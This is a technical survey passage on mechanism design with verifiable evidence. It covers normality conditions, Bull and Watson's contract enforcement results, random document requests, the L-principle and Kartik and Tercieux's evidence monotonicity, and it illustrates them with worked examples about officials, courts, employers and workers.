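Lipman and Seppi arrived at normality from a different problem. They study speakers who send messages in turn to a decision maker who knows little about the speakers' preferences, and ask how much the speakers must be able to prove for the decision maker to draw the right conclusion. Their full reports condition requires each type t to have one piece of evidence, e\*(t), that proves as much as all its evidence together. If T(e) is the set of types that can present e, then T(e\*(t)) must be the intersection of the sets T(e) over all e in E(t). Any type that can present e\*(t) can therefore present everything t can, which is what normality requires.

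Forges and Koessler (2003), in *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types*, study what players can achieve in a game when they can communicate and certify some of their information. Their minimal closure condition requires that a type able to distinguish itself from each of several other types, perhaps with different evidence each time, can also distinguish itself from all of them at once. The lobbyist who can rule out b or c, but not both, violates this condition. When it holds, each type has one piece of evidence that excludes every type it could exclude. The types that remain can present all the evidence that this type can, so minimal closure is also equivalent to normality.

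Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz confirm that all three conditions are equivalent and show that the nested range condition is stronger. In Green and Laffont's model, each claim is labeled with a type and also serves as evidence. The nested range condition requires the claim "t" to be the maximal evidence of type t, whereas normality requires only that type t have some maximal claim.

In one of their examples, types 1 and 2 can each claim to be 1 or 2, while type 3 can claim to be 1 or 3. This violates the nested range condition, because 3 can claim to be 1 and 1 can claim to be 2, but 3 cannot claim to be 2. The structure is still normal, because the claim "2" is maximal evidence for types 1 and 2, and the claim "3" is maximal evidence for type 3.

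Suppose that everyone wants a prize, and the designer wants to give it to types 1 and 2. Rewarding the claim "1" would let type 3 win, so the designer should reward only "2", and type 1 has to claim "2", which is literally false. The claim is false only because of how it is labeled. Under Bull and Watson's translation, a type that can claim "2" counts as able to claim to be either type 1 or type 2, and the nested range condition holds again. This explains how they can derive the nested range condition from normality even though the nested range condition is stronger. Normality implies it when the claims are suitably named, but not for every way of naming them.

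In the grant example from Green and Laffont's model, type 2 can claim "2", as type 1 can, or "3", as type 3 can. Neither claim alone proves as much as the two together, so type 2 has no maximal evidence, and renaming the claims would not change that.

### What a court can enforce

In *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, Bull and Watson apply these ideas to contracts. Two parties sign a contract, do their work and both learn the state. Each then chooses which of their documents to present to a court, and the court moves money between them as the contract specifies. The court never destroys money or gives it to an outsider, because the parties could foresee this and agree to share the money instead. Any money one party receives therefore comes from the other.

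By their main theorem, one party, Ann, can receive more in state a than in state b only if she has positive evidence of a or the other party, Ben, has positive evidence of b. The proof is short. Suppose that neither kind of evidence exists. Then every document Ann has in state a is also available to her in state b, and every document Ben has in state b is also available to him in state a. Let x be the amount Ann receives when she presents what she would normally present in a and Ben presents what he would normally present in b.

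In state b, Ann could receive x by changing what she presents, so she must already receive at least x. In state a, Ben could make Ann receive x by changing what he presents, so she must already receive at most x, or he would gain by switching. Ann therefore receives no more in state a than in state b.

Conversely, if the desired payments meet this condition for every pair of states, the parties can write a contract under which both present everything they have. The court finds the most favourable state that each party can support, then averages the payments for the two states. A party can support a state only if they present every document they would have in it and the opponent presents only documents the opponent would have in it. An extra document can only widen the presenter's choice of states and narrow the opponent's, so neither party gains by withholding documents. When both present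 everything, the payment for each of the two states equals the payment for the true state.

A client might pay a builder according to the wood used. If oak comes with a delivery note and pine does not, the contract can pay the builder more for oak. It can pay more for pine only if the client can prove when the builder has used oak. If each wood comes with its own note, the contract can set any two prices and heavily penalize a builder who shows neither.

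Evidence may also turn up by chance, as Bull and Watson point out in their 2007 paper. Suppose an investment costs an agent 10 and leaves proof half the time. An agent who invested but has no proof looks the same as one who did not invest, so both must receive the same payment. The designer can still encourage investment by paying at least 20 more for proof, which gives an investor at least 10 extra on average.

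A court can ignore many documents without any loss. If a receipt and a cancelled cheque exist in the same states, the court needs only one of them. Testimony that a party can obtain in every state is of no use. If each party has the same documents in two states, the parties face the same game in both. Because one party's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium of a given game leads to the same payments, so partial and full implementation coincide.

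Bond (2006), in *Are cheap talk and hard evidence both needed in the courtroom?*, shows that the result about cheap talk depends on the court never imposing an outcome that is bad for both parties. Suppose the court asks both parties to name the state and makes both pay a fine to an outsider if they disagree. Truthful reports are then an equilibrium, even without documents. Bond finds that cheap talk and such wasteful outcomes each add nothing alone, but together they allow contracts that hard evidence alone does not. Whether cheap talk helps in practice therefore depends on whether the parties can renegotiate before the court collects the fine.

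The theorem also bears on how courts should interpret silence. Bull and Watson cite a case in which prosecutors accused a man named Simons of selling spirits without a licence. Simons did not produce one, and the court took this as sufficient evidence that he had none. The inference is reasonable because a seller with a licence would have every reason to show it. It would be much weaker if the missing document could only have hurt the person who held it.

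If legal discovery worked perfectly, each party would in effect have copies of the other's documents, and whichever party gained from a document would present it. The contract could then set any payments, as long as they were the same in states with the same documents. But when a party says that a document does not exist, the court would need to know the state to tell whether the party is withholding it or telling the truth.

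With more than two parties, the contract must also withstand side deals. Bull and Watson give an example with three parties and three states. In each state, a different party has no documents and should receive 2, while the other two have documents and should pay 1 each. Documents distinguish every pair of states, yet no contract can achieve these payments. The two who should pay could agree to present nothing, and they would gain from this unless the third party still received at least 2. When nobody presents a document, the court cannot tell which party should be paid, so it would have to give at least 2 to all three. This is impossible because the payments must sum to zero.

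## When evidence falls short: control, order and random requests

Under normality, the designer knows what evidence to expect from each type. But agents can present something else, so the designer must also choose an outcome for that case.

### Unexpected evidence

Suppose a government posts officials away from their home regions to prevent favouritism, but every official would rather serve at home. Type X comes from the north and has a northern birth certificate, Q. Type Y comes from the south and has a southern one, S. Both also have a national identity card, R, which does not show the holder's region. Each official must hand in exactly one document.

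Bull and Watson give an example with this structure. The evidence is normal, because Q proves that an official is X and S proves that an official is Y. If officials could only make claims backed by maximal evidence, neither type could lie, and the government could send X south and Y north. But either type can hand in an identity card, R, instead. If the government sends officials who present R north, X will present it, and if it sends them south, Y will. If it flips a coin, both types will be tempted to present R, which gives them an even chance of serving at home, while honesty gives them none. The government cannot punish both types for presenting R, because one of them wants to go north and the other wants to go south.

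A model in which agents only make claims about their types therefore overstates what the government can do. Bull and Watson's extra claim, which anyone can make and which amounts to "no comment", corrects this under strong normality. Strong normality requires normality plus some minimal evidence that every type can present, such as the identity card. One extra claim is enough because an outcome that deters every type from presenting the minimal evidence also deters them from presenting any other unexpected evidence. In the officials' case, the corrected model rightly implies that the government cannot carry out its rule. Strong normality makes this model accurate, but it does not give the government a way to punish R.

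### Refusing evidence

The government would succeed if it could refuse identity cards. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz study when this power is useful. They start from Myerson's 1982 framework for agents who have private information and also take actions, and they treat presenting evidence as one of these actions. Evidence is controllable if a contract can bind the agent to present a particular item, and non-controllable if the agent remains free to present something else, as Bull and Watson assume when they call presenting evidence inalienable. The designer sees what the agent presents in both cases. An agent who presents the wrong item when evidence is controllable breaks the contract and faces a heavy penalty from a court, whereas with non-controllable evidence the designer can respond only with one of the usual outcomes.

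When evidence is controllable, the designer can offer a menu of contracts, each of which pairs an outcome with the evidence the agent must present. The government's menu would be "go south and show a northern birth certificate" or "go north and show a southern one". Each official can fulfil only one of these contracts, and it is the one the government intends. In general, let e(t) be the evidence in the contract meant for type t. The menu works if

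u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) whenever e(t′) is in E(t).

When evidence is non-controllable, the designer can only recommend what to present. Agents must then find it best to report their type honestly and follow the recommendation, so the designer has to consider all the evidence in E(t), including items that don't appear in any contract.

Control helps the designer only by excluding some evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that, without lotteries, a designer with control can implement a rule exactly when a designer without control could implement it after removing some items from the evidence structure while leaving every type with at least one.

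They give two conditions under which control adds nothing. One is that every piece of evidence has a weakest type, meaning that anyone who can present the evidence can also present everything the weakest type can. The designer can then respond to unexpected evidence with the outcome meant for its weakest type. Anyone who presents that evidence could have had the same outcome by imitating the weakest type, so refusing the evidence would not remove any temptation to misreport. The rare coin example meets this condition, since the weakest type who can present nothing is the man who found nothing, and the weakest type who can present the coin is the finder.

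The identity card has no weakest type, because X cannot present S and Y cannot present Q. Suppose we add a third type of official who has only an identity card. This type is now the card's weakest type, so control has no value, but the government is no better off. It has to post the new officials somewhere, and either X or Y will imitate them to serve at home.

Control also adds nothing if some outcome is worst for every type, because the designer can attach that outcome to any evidence it wants to refuse. If all officials would rather serve away from home than lose their jobs, the government can dismiss anyone who hands in an identity card. Large fines work the same way. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz suggest this is why economists who study contracts with payments have rarely asked whether actions a court can verify are also controllable.

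A designer may not need control even if neither condition holds. But if some evidence has no weakest type, control helps for some preferences, and if no outcome is worst for every type, control helps for some evidence structures.

Lotteries can partly replace control. Suppose there are three postings and three types of official, each with a birth certificate and an identity card. Every official values their first choice at 3, their second at 2 and their last at 0. Each posting is the first choice of one type, the second choice of another and the last choice of the third. The government wants to give everyone their second choice. If it gave a fixed posting to people who show only an identity card, that posting would be one type's first choice, and officials of that type would withhold their birth certificates. A random posting is worth only 5/3 on average, less than the 2 they get from their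 second choice, so they all show their birth certificates. With two postings, the coin flip failed because the government wanted to give all officials the one they liked less, and no lottery between the two could be worse for them than that.

If evidence is normal and either of the two conditions holds, neither control nor lotteries expand the set of rules the designer can implement.

### Letting one agent answer another

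The order in which agents speak and present evidence can also matter. In an example from Bull and Watson, two players know which of three states has occurred. Player 2 should pay player 1 an amount of 1 in states X and Z, and nothing in state Y. Player 1 has no evidence. Player 2 must present exactly one document, and in state Y can choose which one.

| State | Player 2 can present | Should player 2 pay? |
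|---|---|---|
| X | Q | yes |
| Y | Q or R | no |
| Z | R | yes |

No mechanism in which the players act simultaneously can achieve this. Because truthful messages are enough, we can suppose that both players report the state, and that player 2 presents Q in state Y. If player 1 reports X while player 2 reports Y and presents Q, the designer cannot tell whether the state is Y and player 1 is lying, or the state is X and player 2 is lying. In the first case there must be no payment, or the lie would succeed, but in the second player 2 must pay. If player 2 instead presents R in state Y, the same problem arises when player 1 reports Z. Choosing between Q and R at random would not help, since player 1 would still have a lie that the chosen document might not refute.

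The designer can solve the problem by having player 1 name a state, which player 2 hears before choosing a document. Player 2 pays nothing if player 1 says "Y" or if the document shows that player 1 lied, and pays 1 otherwise. In state Y, player 2 can refute "X" with R and "Z" with Q, so player 1 gains nothing by lying. In states X and Z, player 2 cannot refute a truthful report.

In the standard theory, the order of moves does not affect what a designer can achieve in Nash equilibrium, because player 2 could tell the designer beforehand how to answer each claim and the designer could answer for player 2. Here, player 2 would plan to answer "X" with R and "Z" with Q. Player 2 could share this plan, but the designer cannot present the documents and player 2 cannot present both at once. If player 2 could, the evidence would be normal and the two documents together would refute both lies, whichever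 one player 1 told. Bull and Watson prove that under normality, simultaneous mechanisms can implement everything that sequential ones can.

Without normality, a three-stage procedure is enough, provided that each player presents evidence only once. The players first report their types privately to the designer. The designer then sends each of them a private message, and finally they all present evidence at the same time. These stages can replace a more complicated procedure because the designer can use the reports to work out how that procedure would have unfolded. The message tells each player the point at which they would have had to present evidence, and they present what they would have presented there. Any deviation has the same effect as one that was possible in the original procedure, where it did not benefit the player. With complete information, the designer can skip the private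 messages and make the reports public. Bull and Watson compare this to a trial, in which the parties make opening statements before presenting evidence.

*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) adapts a courtroom example from Lipman and Seppi that shows how little evidence such a procedure may need. Lawyer 1 wants high damages and lawyer 2 wants low damages. Like the lobbyists described earlier, lawyer 2 can disprove any incorrect amount, but only one. Lawyer 1 names an amount, then lawyer 2 shows a document and names another amount. The judge accepts lawyer 1's amount unless lawyer 2 disproves it, in which case the judge accepts lawyer 2's. Lawyer 1 does best to name the true amount, because lawyer 2 cannot disprove it and would disprove any exaggeration. If lawyer 2 had to choose a document before hearing the claim, the document would probably disprove an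 amount that nobody was going to name.

Agents might also present evidence over several rounds and respond to one another's documents. Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism Design with Partial State Verifiability*, examine when the designer gains from this. Extra rounds help if they let agents present more documents in total. If they do not, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz report that one round of evidence after cheap talk is enough when evidence is normal or some outcome is worst for every type. When neither condition holds, several rounds can let the designer do more, but only if there is more than one agent.

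These results rely on Nash equilibrium, which can be too permissive once agents move in sequence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz point out that an agent may learn from a request for a particular document that someone else has lied. A Nash equilibrium can then depend on a response the agent would not want to carry out. Bull and Watson's example does not have this weakness, because player 2 saves money by exposing player 1's lie.

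### Asking for one document at random

With only one agent, nobody else can expose a lie, but the designer can make a liar uncertain about what evidence they will need. In the earlier example, each applicant can submit only one attachment. X has only Q, Z has only R, and Y can attach either. If applicants choose what to attach, no mechanism can give the prize to Y alone.

Suppose instead that applicants first say who they are. If someone claims to be Y, the designer flips a coin to decide whether to ask for Q or R. An applicant who produces the requested document gets the prize, which is worth 1, and one who doesn't gets a punishment worth −1. Anyone who does not claim to be Y gets 0. Y can always produce the requested document and wins the prize. If X claims to be Y, X can produce the requested document only half the time, so X gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average. X therefore gains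 nothing by lying, and neither does Z.

If the worst the designer can do is withhold the prize, X gets 0.5 on average from lying and 0 from honesty, so X lies. Changing the odds cannot solve this, because if the designer asks for Q with probability p, X expects p from lying and Z expects 1 − p, and these cannot both be zero.

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' version, the prize is $1 and the fine is $10, so a liar loses $4.50 on average. They observe that an agent who claims to be Y in effect shows both documents, since only someone with both can be sure of avoiding the fine. This works only if the agent makes the claim before learning which document the designer wants. If the request came first, X could claim to be Y whenever the designer asked for Q.

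The necessary punishment grows with the number of documents. Suppose Y has n documents, a liar has all but one of them, and the designer is equally likely to ask for each. The liar fails with probability 1/n, so the punishment must be at least n − 1 times as large as the prize, or at least nine times as large if there are ten documents.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show how far this method can go. If evidence is controllable and the penalty for breaking a contract is large enough, random requests achieve as much as letting agents present all their documents at once. The designer can implement a rule if and only if

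u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) whenever E(t) contains everything in E(t′).

No mechanism could do better, because a type that has all of another's evidence can always imitate it perfectly.

If evidence is non-controllable, the designer has to punish with one of the available outcomes. In another of their examples, which resembles one from Deneckere and Severinov, the best outcome is worth 4, the ordinary one 3 and the worst 0. Honest applicants who have only one document get the ordinary outcome. If they lie, they give up a certain 3 for an even chance of 4 or 0, which is worth only 2 on average. A designer who cannot fine anyone can thus deter lies by making the honest outcome worth more than the average payoff from lying.

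Honest agents never suffer the punishment in these models. In practice, though, an honest applicant who has misplaced one of the documents might well be reluctant to claim to be Y. Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider large fines of this kind unnatural in many settings. Normality removes the need for random requests, but designers may still want to use lotteries as punishments, as with the three postings.

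### Choosing which claim to check

Ben-Porath and colleagues credit Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) with first recognising the value of random requests. In its model, the designer either accepts or rejects an agent who always wants to be accepted. Rejection is the worst outcome for the agent, so the designer cannot deter every lie and instead tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

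In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker who did well in both previous jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. Choosing whom to call plays the same role as requesting one document. The table shows the probability of a wrong decision about each of three types of worker if all of them claim to have done well in both jobs.

| Employer's rule | Did well in both | Did well only in the first | Did well only in the second |
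|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Call the first employer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Call one at random | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row adds up to 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no mechanism can bring this total below 1, a result they call the L-principle. A worker who did well in both jobs will make some claim, and rejecting that worker is a mistake. If the employer instead calls the worker's first employer and accepts a good report, someone who did well only in the first job can make the same claim and get hired. If the employer calls the second, someone who did well only in the second job can do so. Every response therefore leads to a mistake about at least one of the three types, and randomizing among responses only spreads the mistakes across the types.

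If these three types are equally common, all three rules lead to the same number of mistakes. Randomness reduces mistakes in other cases. Suppose a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one witness. Each testimony can take any of ten values, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The judge can ask the suspect's lawyer to state both testimonies, and then check one at random. If the testimonies differ, the lawyer tells the truth and the judge releases the suspect. If they match, the lawyer has to misstate one of them, and the judge misses the lie half the time. There are ten matching combinations, so the judge makes five mistakes on average across the 100. Without randomness, the judge would make at least nine.

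Sometimes it is better to let the agent choose what the designer checks. Suppose a worker's performance in each of two past jobs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and an employer wants to hire workers whose two numbers total at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and requires at least 1/2, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. Asking workers to state both numbers and checking one at random does no better. If workers instead choose which job is checked, and are hired if their number for it is at least 2/3, only a sixth of the decisions are wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to prove that no mechanism, with or without randomness, can improve on this.

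With two facts to check and a finite number of types, there is an optimal rule that, for each claim, either always gives the same response or flips a fair coin between two. The possible responses are to reject the agent, check one fact or check the other. Such a rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share d of agents deserve acceptance, rejecting everyone is wrong with probability d, while checking one fact at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2. The smaller of these is never more than 1/3.

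### Learning everything from one test

When the designer's response can vary by degrees, a single check may reveal everything. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a firm that wants to know a programmer's skill in mathematics, x, and in coding, y, but can test only one of them. The programmer wants the firm to believe that the total, x + y, is as high as possible, perhaps because their salary depends on it.

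The firm asks the candidate to choose the probability p of taking the mathematics test, and expects an honest candidate to choose x/(x + y). Someone with x = 0.6 and y = 0.2 should choose 0.75. The firm estimates total skill by dividing the test score by the probability of that test. It gets the correct total of 0.8 whether the candidate takes the mathematics test (0.6/0.75) or the coding test (0.2/0.25). It can then subtract the score from the total to find the other skill.

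Suppose the candidate chooses some other probability q, strictly between 0 and 1. The average estimate is then

q × x/q + (1 − q) × y/(1 − q) = x + y.

For example, if the candidate above chooses 0.5, the firm's estimate is 1.2 after the mathematics test and 0.4 after the coding test, which still averages 0.8. Choosing 0 or 1 gives an estimate that leaves out one of the skills. The candidate therefore cannot gain by misreporting, and a risk-averse candidate strictly prefers honesty because it gives the same estimate after either test. The firm does not need to know how common different skill levels are.

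Whether one test is enough depends on how the two skills combine. Let V(x, y) be the candidate's payoff when the firm believes that the skills are x and y. More skill never lowers V, and V(0, 0) = 0. Suppose that the firm treats a candidate whose test contradicts their claim as having no skill at all. Someone who has only the first skill might claim to have both, and would succeed whenever the firm tested the first. If the firm tests the first skill with probability p, honesty requires p × V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0). For someone with only the second skill, it requires (1 − p) × V(x, y) ≤ V(0, y). Adding these gives

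V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

Carroll and Egorov prove that, with two skills, the firm can learn everything if and only if this inequality holds for all x and y. It holds when the skills are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less valuable. If only the better skill matters, for instance, the firm can test whichever skill the candidate says is higher. The inequality fails when the skills are complements. If only the weaker skill matters, someone with a single skill gets nothing by reporting honestly, and the firm cannot always test both skills.

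Carroll and Egorov show that when skills are substitutes, full learning remains possible even if the firm has to believe the test result. In that case, the firm doesn't have to treat a candidate as having no skill when the test has just shown some, which may seem harsh or even irrational.

The inequality also explains when random requests can give the prize to Y alone. Relative to the punishment of −1, the prize is worth 2, and honesty is worth 1 to each of X and Z. The method works, but only barely, because 2 ≤ 1 + 1 holds with equality. If the worst outcome is getting no prize, the prize is worth 1 and honesty is worth nothing to X and Z. The method then fails because the inequality would require 1 ≤ 0 + 0, which is false.

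## Full implementation in Nash equilibrium: evidence monotonicity

In the models so far, the designer has mostly needed only one equilibrium to give the right outcome. Full implementation also requires the designer to eliminate every equilibrium with a wrong outcome, such as the one in the energy example where the threat of a blackout kept Alice and Bob making the same false report.

### Maskin monotonicity

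An equilibrium breaks down only if someone has a reason to leave it. Suppose a mechanism without evidence gives the desired outcome f(s) in state s. If the state is s′ instead, the agents can still play the same strategies. These remain an equilibrium unless some agent now prefers an outcome that they could have had in s but did not want. So if the designer wants different outcomes in s and s′, there must be an agent i and an outcome a such that

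u_i(f(s), s) ≥ u_i(a, s) and u_i(a, s′) > u_i(f(s), s′),

where u_i(a, s) is agent i's payoff from outcome a in state s. A social choice function is Maskin-monotonic if there is a preference reversal of this kind whenever f(s) and f(s′) differ. The energy authority's rule passes. Alice ranks oil above coal in state 1 but below it in state 2, and Bob ranks gas above coal in state 2 but below it in state 1.

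Maskin proved in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999, circulated since 1977) that with three or more agents, this condition is also sufficient if the rule satisfies no veto power. No veto power requires the rule to choose any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first.

If preferences are the same in every state, there are no reversals, so only constant rules are Maskin-monotonic. This excludes many ordinary problems. For example, a plaintiff wants high damages and a defendant wants low ones, however much harm the defendant did, so no mechanism based on cheap talk can guarantee that the damages depend on the harm.

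### Evidence with a cost

Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, add evidence to Maskin's problem. As in Bull and Watson's model, each agent sends a message and presents one piece of evidence, but presenting evidence e now costs agent i an amount c_i(e, s), which can depend on the state, so the agent's payoff from outcome a is

u_i(a, s) − c_i(e, s).

We can set the lowest evidence cost in each state to zero. With hard evidence, an item costs nothing in the states where the agent has it, and more than any outcome could be worth in all other states. The model also covers evidence that an agent could fabricate at a moderate cost. If every item costs nothing in every state, the model reduces to cheap talk.

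Kartik and Tercieux require two things of a mechanism. In each state, an equilibrium must exist and every equilibrium must lead to the desired outcome. And in every equilibrium, all agents must present evidence that costs them nothing in that state. The reason for the second requirement is that neither the designer nor the agents value evidence for its own sake, so any cost of producing it is a waste. It is a substantial restriction, since a designer willing to let agents bear such costs could often do more. (Partial implementation with costly evidence is a separate subject.)

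### The condition

The designer can choose which free evidence to expect from each agent in each state. Call this e\*_i(s). A social choice function is evidence-monotonic if the designer can make these choices so that, whenever f(s) and f(s′) differ, some agent i has an outcome a and evidence e for which

u_i(f(s), s) ≥ u_i(a, s) − c_i(e, s)

and

u_i(a, s′) − c_i(e, s′) > u_i(f(s), s′) − c_i(e\*_i(s), s′).

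In words, there is some combination of outcome and evidence that the agent prefers to following the plan for s when the state is s′, but not when it is s. The change may come from the agent's preferences over outcomes, as in Maskin's condition, or from the cost of the evidence. Every Maskin-monotonic rule is therefore evidence-monotonic, and if all evidence is cheap talk the two conditions are the same.

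To see that the condition is necessary, take any mechanism that fully implements f. For each state s, pick an equilibrium in s and let e\*_i(s) be the evidence that agent i presents in it. This evidence is free in s, as the definition of implementation requires. Suppose that no agent has a reversal between s and s′. In s, no agent prefers any combination of outcome and evidence that they could reach by deviating from the equilibrium for s, so no agent prefers one in s′ either. The same messages and evidence are therefore an equilibrium in s′, with outcome f(s). Since every equilibrium in s′ must give f(s′), f(s) = f(s′).

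A hiring problem shows how a sensible rule can fail. An employer wants to give a job to the ablest worker and pay a wage equal to what that worker produces. Workers can show ability by acquiring an education that is otherwise useless and costs abler people less. In state s, the first worker would produce 10 and the second 8. In state s′, the first would produce only 6. The only free evidence is having no education, so in s nobody studies and the first worker gets the job at a wage of 10. In s′, the first worker's costs are higher and the second's are unchanged, so nobody has gained a reason to deviate. The first worker can therefore still get the job at 10, even though the second is now abler.

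### One dissenter or several

Evidence monotonicity is also sufficient if there are at least three agents and the environment is economic. An environment is economic if, in every state and for every outcome, at least two agents would prefer a different outcome. This condition holds, for instance, when the agents divide a sum of money that they all want, because at most one of them can get all of it.

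In Kartik and Tercieux's mechanism, each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number, and presents a piece of evidence. The rule for choosing the final outcome depends on how far the agents agree.

- If everyone names the same state s, the outcome f(s) and the same number, and presents the evidence expected in s, the designer chooses f(s).
- If exactly one agent departs from this, the designer asks whether the dissenter's proposal, together with the evidence they presented, would have made them better off in state s than going along. If not, the designer grants the proposal. If so, the outcome is still f(s).
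- In all other cases, whoever named the highest number gets the outcome they proposed. The designer breaks ties by a fixed order.

Honest agreement is an equilibrium because an agent who dissents alone can get nothing better. Suppose instead that everyone names s when the true state is s′, and that the designer wants different outcomes in the two states. By evidence monotonicity, some agent can make a proposal that would not benefit them in s but does in s′. The designer will grant it because the agent would have no reason to make it in s, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

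The agents also cannot disagree in equilibrium. If there is one dissenter, any other agent can dissent too, name a higher number and get whatever they want. At least two agents are dissatisfied with any outcome, so at least one agent besides the dissenter will do this. If several agents already dissent, the same reasoning applies to everyone. The designer needs three agents to identify a lone dissenter, because when only two agents report and they disagree, either could be lying.

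Kartik and Tercieux also show that, in this setting, a designer who could choose the agents' evidence as well as the outcome would do no better. That power can matter when the environment is not economic. In one of their examples, three agents always agree on which of two outcomes is better, and the designer always wants the other one. One agent has a document specific to each state, and another document that exists in both. As with the officials' identity cards, any outcome the designer chooses when the agent presents the common document is the one all the agents want in one of the states.

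The no-veto-power condition can replace the assumption of an economic environment when evidence is hard, but not when it is costly. With costly evidence, an agent may incur a cost to present evidence in order to get an outcome that everyone else ranks first. That outcome is correct and nobody wants to deviate, but the definition of implementation does not allow the agent to bear this cost.

### The trouble with naming the highest number

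A standard objection to the contest over numbers is that it rules out disagreement without an account of what people would do if they disagreed. The contest removes unwanted equilibria because there is no highest whole number, so each agent who wants a different outcome can always outbid the others. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (Jackson, 1992) shows how much such "tail-chasing" can appear to achieve. If the designer may use any mechanism and assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, then every rule can be implemented under a basic condition on preferences.

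A common substitute is the modulo game, in which agents choose from a finite list of numbers and the remainder of their sum picks the winner. This gives each agent a best reply, but as *Direct Implementation with Evidence* notes, it also has unwanted equilibria in which agents choose at random. (Kartik and Tercieux's mechanism, as described above, deals only with equilibria in which agents do not randomise. They explain that existing methods can extend it.)

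The best reply to the objection is that the general construction shows what is possible in principle, and designers may find more realistic mechanisms for particular settings. The objection also applies to only half of the theorem, because the proof that evidence monotonicity is necessary does not use the contest. A more natural mechanism therefore cannot implement a rule that fails the condition, unless it in effect changes the evidence structure, for example through random requests for documents or repeated rounds of evidence. When the designer can use transfers, *Direct Implementation with Evidence* replaces the contest with a mechanism in which agents only name a state and present one piece of evidence, which works even for two agents.

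A different limitation is that the agents must know each other's evidence. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) drops this assumption and finds another necessary and sufficient condition, called No Perfect Deceptions.

### Disproof needs a reward

Suppose now that all evidence is hard and preferences are the same in every state, so only evidence can distinguish the states. If the agents all claim that the state is s when it is really s′, their lie can be exposed in two ways. The evidence that the designer expects in s may not exist in s′, in which case someone fails to produce it. Or an agent may have evidence in s′ that does not exist in s, and can use it to disprove the claim.

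An agent will disprove the claim only if they gain from doing so. In the energy example, Alice would withhold a document that proved state 1, because the claim that the state is 2 already gets her gas. The authority could get her to present it only by offering her something she likes more than gas. The second way therefore works only if f(s) is not already the favourite outcome of the agent who can disprove s. Kartik and Tercieux call a rule nonsatiated if, for any outcome it selects, the designer could give each agent something better.

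Their example of splitting money among workers by output shows how a reward can work without the designer ever paying it. The designer wants to divide $120 among three workers according to how much each has produced. All three know everyone's output. Each can show the designer some or all of what they made, but no more.

Suppose three workers have made 3, 2 and 1 units, and the designer wants to divide $120 in proportion, paying them $60, $40 and $20. In each state, the designer expects the workers to bring everything they made in that state. If they all claim that the first worker made 4 units, she cannot bring the fourth. If they all claim that she made 2, she would get only $48, but she can disprove the claim by bringing the third unit. Nobody who had made only 2 units could bring 3, so the designer can safely grant whatever she asks for, including the whole $120. Any false claim gets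 at least one worker's output wrong, so one of these two arguments always applies.

The designer could even pay people less for producing more. This would be impossible with one worker, because she would hide some of her output. Here the other two workers report what she made, and if she brings less than that, she is the lone dissenter and gains nothing. All three could agree to understate her output, which would raise her pay under such a rule. But she could then do even better by bringing the missing unit and asking for the whole sum, so this agreement would not last either.

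Kartik and Tercieux show that a rule is evidence-monotonic if it never gives the entire sum to one worker. This condition is needed because if the first worker gets the full $120 for making 2 units and less for making 3, the designer can't offer her anything that would persuade her to bring the third unit.

### One state against several

Even with generous rewards, full implementation may require more than a difference in the available evidence between every two states. Suppose that two propositions, a and b, may each be true or false, and that an expert can prove either one if it is true but has time to present only one proof. Other people know the truth but have no evidence, and everyone's preferences are the same in all four states.

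| Which are true | The expert can present |
|---|---|
| Neither | nothing |
| Only a | nothing, or a proof of a |
| Only b | nothing, or a proof of b |
| Both | nothing, a proof of a, or a proof of b |

The expert's options differ in every state, but if everyone claims that both propositions are true when only a is, no one can disprove it. The designer can deter this claim only by expecting a document that the expert lacks, namely the proof of b. Deterring the same claim when only b is true would mean expecting the proof of a instead. The expert can present only one proof, so the designer must choose the same outcome when both propositions are true as in one of the states where only one is true.

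So the evidence must distinguish "both" from the other states as a set, as well as from each of them separately. Kartik and Tercieux define this property, distinguishability, in terms of all the agents' evidence together. A state is distinguishable from a set of other states if no subset of them, taken together, offers exactly the combinations of evidence available in that state. A nonsatiated rule is evidence-monotonic if and only if each state is distinguishable from the set of states that violate Maskin's condition when paired with it.

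Kartik and Tercieux present the example with three or more experts who can each give one proof, but by their own definition the difficulty does not arise there, because one expert can prove a while another proves b. It arises only if a single expert holds both proofs and has time to give just one. Under normality, comparing states two at a time is enough, and for nonsatiated rules and constant preferences the condition reduces to measurability, which requires only that the outcome be the same in states with the same evidence.

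When preferences change between states, the designer can combine evidence with information about preferences. Documents may separate some pairs of states and preference reversals others, so the designer can still implement a rule that neither could support alone.

### A slight dislike of lying

Even small costs can be useful. Suppose each agent's "evidence" is just a statement of what the state is, and a false statement lowers the agent's utility by a tiny amount ε, perhaps through discomfort. This is not hard evidence, because everyone can make every statement. Yet Kartik and Tercieux show that every social choice function is then evidence-monotonic.

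Suppose that everyone states s when the truth is s′. An agent can switch to stating s′ while still proposing the outcome f(s). This switch saves ε in s′ but would have cost ε in s. The reversal that the condition requires therefore exists for every pair of states, whatever the agents think of the outcomes. Only one agent in each state needs to have this preference for honesty. The size of ε doesn't matter because, when everyone tells the same lie, one agent can be honest without changing the outcome.

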